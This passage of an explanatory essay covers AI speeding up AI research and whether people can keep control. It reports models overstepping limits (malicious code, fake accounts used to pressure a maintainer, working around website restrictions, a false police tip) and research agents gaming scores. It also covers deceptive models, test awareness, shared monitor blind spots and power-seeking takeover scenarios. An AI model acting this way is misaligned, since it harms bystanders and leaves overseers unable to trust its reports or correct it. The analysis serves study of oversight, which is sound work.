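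Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down. In a METR trial that Kwa describes, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their tools were older and many had little practice with them, so the size of that error is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of Anthropic staff offered little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

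A new randomised trial would be the obvious remedy, but developers have become reluctant to work without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that they held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because those tasks might be assigned to the "AI-disallowed" condition. A trial that leaves out such tasks will understate how much AI helps.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

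METR's assessment is the best outside evidence so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted it. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

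The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

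Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the evidence of acceleration, because it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace.

METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

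However, training accounts for only part of the compute a laboratory uses. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points to the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Counting the increase in experimental compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This objection matters for forecasting because a company cannot keep scaling up experiments as cheaply as it can copy software. It matters less for assigning credit or blame, since on Tadepalli's account AI made the extra compute worth buying.

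Benchmark progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress even if people invent it without AI's help.

Most of the key evidence on whether AI is causing the acceleration is secret. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also redacted, so readers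 have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

### A threshold set at two

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

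Anthropic's public and private statements differed in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just under two. It also says that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

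Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to apply such a rule mechanically. Defensible methods give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, so whoever chooses the method, currently Anthropic, largely decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

### Why a doubling does not close the loop

Cotra argues that if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. An AI system's capability depends on training compute and software. If compute grows at its usual rate, software must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight and so squares the figure, which implies a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find, so the speed-up needed today may be nearer 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up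 of about 12 times.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. Handing coding over to machines raises the pace once, and it keeps rising only if each new model takes over more of the remaining work, or does its share better, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth model's explosive, steady and fading cases look almost the same at first, and a year of data with an error range this wide cannot separate them.

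The high benchmark scores don't settle this question either, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with a clear goal and a known way to check the answer. A system could do very well on them and still depend on people to notice which problems are worth solving. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. That is a fair description of much AI research, but it better supports a forecast of faster progress under human direction, the future Anthropic considers most likely, than one of research without people.

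METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic has disclosed one bottleneck, which is human code review. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review limits the overall pace of development, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company has added an automated Claude reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

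### No sign of it in the wider economy

US economic statistics look ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. The government's revised estimate puts economic growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%. That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate the economy would take about 16 years to double, which is close to Hanson's figure for the industrial era and far from the weeks or months he suggests for the next era. Some of the growth comes from companies investing in AI, which adds to output whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive.

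AI companies' revenue shows stronger signs of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic made up more of the total, which can happen without either company's growth accelerating.

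These figures are evidence against any claim that an economy-wide explosion is already under way. They are compatible with METR's findings, because a few thousand people at an AI company could double their pace without noticeably changing national productivity, and businesses can be slow to trust a new system with important work.

### Who says the singularity has started?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". The term "event horizon" is Vinge's, but Altman's argument is closer to Kurzweil's. He expects the change to feel gradual to those living through it, and he gives dated predictions of what AI will do next, which a true event horizon would make impossible. He also calls the help that AI gives researchers a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*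 reports that OpenAI has since written of "early signs" of full recursive self-improvement.

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he did more personal coding over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk's claim relies on the loosest sense of "singularity", a striking increase in speed. Holz's experience fits Anthropic's data on code quite well, and the same limits apply to it.

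Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its June essay, uses the strictest sense and doesn't say that it has begun. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports his argument that recursive self-improvement is the likely next step, with each version of Claude perhaps building the next. In May 2026 he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60%, so by his standard the singularity is a forecast.

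### The sceptics and the new proofs

The fullest sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products from it, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took a generation or more to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, since a bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work. They doubt that more research output means proportionately more progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas.

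AI has helped produce original results on questions that had defeated experts for decades, which makes some sceptics' stronger claim, that AI can only rearrange what people already know, very hard to defend. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October an Anthropic model found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard. AI also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

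These mathematical results are weaker evidence about the closed loop. Mathematicians had already posed the problems and agreed on what would count as an answer, and a computer can check a formal proof. There is no comparable check on the choice of which AI experiment to run next, and finding out whether it was a good choice may take months and a great deal of computing power. The October result comes closest to AI research, because inventing better algorithms is part of that work, but an algorithm that matters in theory might not make any model cheaper to train.

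The proofs don't undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which never depended on AI being unable to find them, and the productivity figures are what they would expect. Anthropic's data are harder to reconcile with the argument. The share of code written by Claude rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about fifteen months, so at least one organisation reorganised its central activity very quickly. AI companies can make this change unusually easily because their staff build the tools and can test code before relying on it. But an intelligence explosion in software would also take place at these companies. Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and factories would delay the effects on most people's lives without necessarily slowing the research.

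## Can people keep control by supervising each step of the transition?

People can supervise AI fairly well where they can score the result, such as whether a program runs faster or whether a model gives fewer deceptive answers on a test. Their supervision is much less reliable when faults are rare but serious, or when the task is to decide which research is worth doing. Supporters of gradual and mediated control expect AI to do much of the supervising, so keeping control would depend heavily on how far people can trust the AI supervisors.

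### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that the transition will feel "impressive but manageable" to the people living through it. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he says people can adapt to almost anything and society will be getting rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

He suggests two steps. Developers first solve alignment, by which he means a robust guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. They then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Society sets broad limits, users have wide freedom within them, and people learn from what goes wrong.

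Learning from mistakes takes time, but Altman also imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. If society needs two years to notice and correct a mistake, AI would do 20 years' worth of research in that time at the slower rate and 240 years' worth at the faster one. His own example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which still keeps people scrolling against their long-term wishes even though society has had more than a decade to fix it.

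In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complains that Altman tries in his essay to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Altman does make the good outcome depend on solving alignment first, but he doesn't explain how to solve it or what should happen if superintelligence arrives before then.

### Drexler's many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that developers build many AI services instead of the single self-rewriting agent that people usually picture. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a text or writing up an experiment. Developing new services would itself be a service. AI would still speed up its own development, but the improvement would be spread across many research tools, and agents would be among the products.

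Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in such a system. They can participate in the research, which may slow it down. They can guide it by setting goals and assessing results. They can monitor it by watching what information and resources it uses and what its products can do, and step in if something looks dangerous. He argues that people could stop participating and still guide and monitor the research as it runs at full speed, because research on algorithms and training methods need not directly affect the outside world. The danger comes mainly from applications, which people would develop separately.

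People would also need AI advisers that don't manipulate them, and Drexler proposes changing what developers optimise for. Suppose plan A is worth 10 points if carried out and plan B is worth 20, but clients accept A 90% of the time and B only 30%. An adviser built to maximise results recommends A, because its expected value is 9 and B's is 6. That adviser could score even higher by misleading clients into accepting B. An adviser built to maximise a plan's value *if the client accepts it* recommends B and gains nothing by misleading anyone. Drexler acknowledges that the market might still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

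Drexler's case rested partly on a forecast that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. That forecast has held up poorly, since AI companies now build such agents, and some of them delegate hours of work to other agents. He was more accurate about the research process, which today involves many tools and many copies of models working alongside people. Developers can still follow his advice to keep systems narrow if they are willing to give up the convenience of a general agent.

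### People in charge of an AI workforce

Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most AI development while people set research directions and judge the results. People and AI would together build the tools needed to verify the AI's output. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Each person would be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers. Someone who spent a 40-hour week only on checking would have 24 minutes for each worker's weekly output with 100 workers, and 2.4 minutes with 1,000.

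Altman, Drexler and Anthropic all rely, to different degrees, on four assumptions:

- Review keeps pace with output.
- Failures show up early, while they are still small.
- People can reverse mistakes.
- The AI systems that help to supervise are trustworthy.

### Does review keep pace?

Suppose AI produces 1,000 changes to a company's software in one quarter, and the company's reviewers can read exactly 1,000 a quarter. If output then doubles every quarter while the number of reviewers stays the same, after n quarters they can read 1/2ⁿ of the changes.

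| Quarters later | Changes produced | Share that people read | Changes nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 6.25% | 15,000 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 0.4% | 255,000 |

Hiring barely helps, since doubling the number of reviewers buys a single quarter.

Reviewers can still measure the general quality of the work by reading a small share of the changes. If 1% of changes are faulty, a random sample of 1,000 will usually put the fault rate within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth, however many changes there are. But reviewers can't rely on this to find rare disasters. If one change in 100,000 is catastrophic, the last row of the table contains two or three catastrophic changes, and the sample has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

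The obvious remedy is to have AI review every change. Anthropic, where human code review is already a bottleneck, does this with an automated reviewer that would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That figure covers only bugs the company's engineers had already missed, so it isn't a general catch rate, but it can serve as an illustration. Suppose 1% of changes contain a serious fault, people find every fault in the changes they read, and the AI reviewer finds a third of the rest. Then 100 faults get through in the fourth quarter and 1,700 in the eighth. If the AI reviewer caught 90%, 255 would get through in the eighth. The reviewer's miss rate would have to halve every quarter to keep the number of missed faults steady.

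People can also check the outcome instead of reading the work. This is effective wherever someone is already counting what matters. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. An engineer could confirm that result from the error count.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. This could be because Claude's work is improving or because reviewers are tired or overloaded. The company's measure of success doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because another copy of Claude judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if it needed no corrections.

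### Do failures show up early?

In 2026, Claude models did things that the people testing and using them had not intended. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic then disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

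These cases partly support the gradual approach, since the failures were discovered before they did serious damage and at least one developer changed its practice. But they happened during testing and internal use, the stage at which Drexler hoped AI would have no direct effect on the world. Some also went unnoticed for a while. Fortune reported in October that a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the police were angry that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

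When the institute replayed its test, newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside one.

Outside reviewers can catch errors that a company has missed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the danger that AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field. So some of the reassurance came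 from releasing the model and seeing what happened. Learning about a model this way is sensible when it can do only limited harm, but would be far too dangerous if the first failure could be catastrophic.

### Can people reverse mistakes?

Staged release is meant to keep mistakes small enough to reverse. A developer gives a new model to a few people, watches what happens and then widens access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November.

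In cybersecurity, delaying a model's release gives defenders a head start, but they can still run out of time. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too powerful to release publicly. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find weaknesses in important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and the people responsible for fixing the software could not keep up.

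A release gate worked in one recent case. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

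Testing revealed a problem, and managers acted on it despite the commercial cost, which turned out to be modest because a successor was ready within about two months. The case doesn't show what a company would do if a safe successor were a year away and a rival were about to overtake it. Passing a test on the second attempt is also weaker evidence than failing it on the first, since developers may have trained the new model, even unintentionally, to do well on those tests.

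A gate at release also comes too late to control recursive self-improvement. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and help build the next model, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. To slow that process, the company would need a second gate before internal use.

Faults become harder to reverse as development speeds up. If a new generation of AI takes a year to build, a fault that people discover after two months has affected only one generation. If a generation takes two weeks, four more have appeared by then, and each may have inherited the fault or helped to hide it. Withdrawing the original model wouldn't repair its successors. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can't withdraw the model at all.

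### Can people trust AI to supervise AI?

The hardest case is a supervisor that is less capable than the system it supervises. Researchers study a small version of it by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They want to know whether the strong model will use its full ability or merely copy its teacher's mistakes. The usual score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

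(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings, and recovered 97% after five more days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

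The agents had some advantages, since they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that unlimited scoring in effect turned the final test into a practice test, so the 97% probably includes some luck and fitting to the test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, while another method made the coding results worse. When researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

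The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which bypassed the teacher. Others worked out the correct answer by changing a single prediction and watching whether the score went up. The researchers found and disqualified such entries, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They also had an answer key, which people supervising a system that knows more than they do would often lack.

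In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had proposed methods for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

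Their safeguards are a useful example of supervision by AI. An agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, a monitoring model read the code before it ran, and a separate program did the scoring. Further checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The true rate could be higher, because any cheating that the monitors missed was not counted. The agents and the monitor that approved their code were also both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots.

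Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker AI could help align a stronger one, which is what matters most for this route. Claude Sonnet 5 designed alignment training for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% in a behavioural audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable, at 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a superintelligence would be much further ahead of its supervisors. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

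All these tasks had a score to aim at, but much safety research has none, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 46, a difference that luck could nearly explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

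Human judgment wasn't especially reliable either. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% applies to pairs on which they felt sure after a discussion and gave clearly different scores. People need time to talk in order to judge results well, and a rapid transition would take that time away.

Other tests also find that AI has poor research judgment. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% on choices between research options, no better than chance. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers, who were not told which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success. A hurried reviewer could easily approve a well-written proposal for a bad experiment.

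For now, this weakness helps keep people in charge, because their judgment is worth waiting for. It also means that AI can't yet replace that judgment in safety research. This source of control lasts only until AI's judgment improves, and Wen and colleagues suspect that running huge numbers of cheap experiments might make good taste unnecessary. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind, because the most serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slower and more expensive.

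### Is human guidance a design choice?

Some writers think people are losing control because of how they build AI, and that they could build it differently. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) argues that nobody can understand or take apart the inner structure of today's neural networks, which makes them "inherently uncontrollable and unreliable" beyond statistical guarantees. Because AI is an engineering product made for human use, Erden thinks people can reasonably want one they understand at some level. Erden looks to developmental biology for a better design. If such a design is possible, human guidance remains partly a matter of choice. Erden acknowledges that there is still no mainstream way to build a reliably modular structure into neural networks.

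Drexler makes a similar argument about organisations. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions in areas where speed is critical, such as missile defence and financial trading. But in strategy, quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, so leaders who give up the final choice gain little and take on a growing risk.

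The usual reply is that competition will remove any human step that slows development. Suppose two companies each need two months to build a new generation of AI, and one of them spends another month reviewing each one. In a year, the careful company builds four generations and its rival builds six. Anthropic thinks slowing down would probably be good for the world, but fears that a company that slowed down alone would let less cautious developers catch up.

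Drexler would have people monitor development while it continues, without delaying it. But if developers don't wait for the reviewers' verdict, the reviewers can only find mistakes after the fact. Developers then depend more on being able to reverse those mistakes, which gets harder as the generations get shorter.

Competition won't remove every human step. Customers want products that do what they need, so companies have good reason to keep people involved in deciding what to build. The steps most at risk are those that delay a developer while mainly protecting everyone else. A company has much less reason to keep those unless its leaders or customers insist on them or the law requires them.

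### What this route claims for survival and autonomy

Supervising each step is supposed to prevent an existential catastrophe by letting people find and fix smaller failures first. This is plausible for dangers that give warning, such as a tendency to deceive that shows up in tests. It protects much less against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, or against a rare fault that does irreversible damage the first time it appears.

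The claim about autonomy is that people will keep making the important decisions while AI does the work, but the proposals differ on which people. In Anthropic's scenario they are mostly the staff of AI companies, whose control over their models doesn't give anyone else a say. Altman wants society as a whole to set the limits, but he proposes only that the world start a conversation about what they should be. Even if supervision inside the laboratories were perfect, people elsewhere could still gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work.

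## Could people lose control even if the transition is slow?

People could lose control even during a slow transition because much of their influence comes from being needed. Employers need workers, companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI met those needs instead, people could keep their votes and legal rights, but these could count for less each year. The argument is less convincing for whoever owns the AI, since they would lose influence last, if at all.

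### Christiano's whimper and bang

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from those they can't. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it helps with persuading Bob far more than with advising him.

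Institutions that use AI would therefore get better at hitting their targets while the targets drifted away from what people wanted. A police force might aim for fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security. At first it would do this by preventing crime, but later it might hide its failures and pressure people who complain. People could correct the target for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them, and they would leave the corrections to AI as well.

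Christiano expects many people to sense that something has gone wrong, but he thinks their attempts at reform would be poorly directed. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer for a while, so they might never all agree that there was a problem. He calls this scenario "going out with a whimper".

In his other ending, a "bang", training may produce AI systems that seek influence, since being helpful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left society unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. These systems seek power, but they get their chance only because people have come to depend on them. A society that is good at stopping small failures might also never suffer the medium-sized failure that would have prompted a serious response.

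Christiano later said on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, that people couldn't take back work they had delegated to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to take it back.

Both endings assume that developers have failed to solve alignment. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its operator asked.

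### When institutions stop needing people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well at present, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
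4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so a loss in one speeds up losses in the others.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case they can't even support themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is hard to test because no society has ever run without human labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and consumers can spend mainly because they earn. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary customers want. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Expecting this shift could speed it up, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that AI may soon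 replace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or a basic income while they control less and less of a booming economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep it alive. A small early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which became part of the training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread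 partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

States need their citizens to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. AI could have the same effect. Suppose a government's only revenue is a 30% tax on wages and the profits of AI companies. The figures in this example are invented, and the amounts are in billions.

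| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 500 | 200 |
| AI companies' profits | 20 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 150 | 60 |
| Tax on AI companies | 6 | 150 | 900 |
| Revenue lost if people withhold half their tax | 48% | 25% | 3% |

The government becomes about five times richer, and a tax protest that would once have crippled it becomes a nuisance. Its reasons for spending also change. Suppose a school programme costs 15 billion a year and raises wages by 10%. The extra tax from those wages is 18 billion a year at the start, 15 billion after ten years and 6 billion after twenty. By then the government can afford the schools more easily, but it no longer has a financial reason to run them.

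The source of a state's revenue doesn't by itself determine whether its people keep control. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would make people depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed them. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An automated army would also have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

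### Would everyone lose, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that humanity can lose its wages and still have an income. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Those people would also still be the ones paying for culture. Davidson therefore expects a small elite to hold enormous power. He finds it hard to see how heads of government and AI companies would lose control too, if truthful AI advisers warned them of what was coming. He guesses that every human losing power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

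Kulveit replied in the comments that investments are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights, so this arrangement relies more on the state. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king now has little say over the money. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution more than the person nominally in charge. In *Paths to failure* (2023), O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues similarly imagine leaders who rely on AI for more and more decisions until they are figureheads.

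Another commenter answered that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and James II was overthrown. This history fits an open struggle at least as well as a gradual loss of power.

Ownership may also be narrower than Davidson's argument suggests. Another comment noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with AI advisers. It suggested that this was due to consumer protection law and rules that discourage companies from going public, not misaligned AI.

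Davidson's objection succeeds against the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, at least while AI systems own no property. But much of the claim still holds for people outside a small elite, who would have no wages, few investments and a government that didn't need them. They would lose about as much autonomy whether AI systems or a few hundred people made the decisions. Who makes the decisions matters more for existential risk, because a human elite could still change its mind, lose a power struggle or share what it owned.

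### Small harms that add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the actions of a superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The outcomes may be equally bad, but the two kinds of risk call for different safeguards.

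Her example is set in 2040 and called "the perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers have used household devices against power grids and communications. None of this is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

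The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be visible, whereas relative disempowerment could happen in a peaceful and prosperous world. Backup power supplies and better security would help against such a collapse, but they would do little for citizens whom their government no longer needed.

The weakest step is the claim that society couldn't recover. Earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years.

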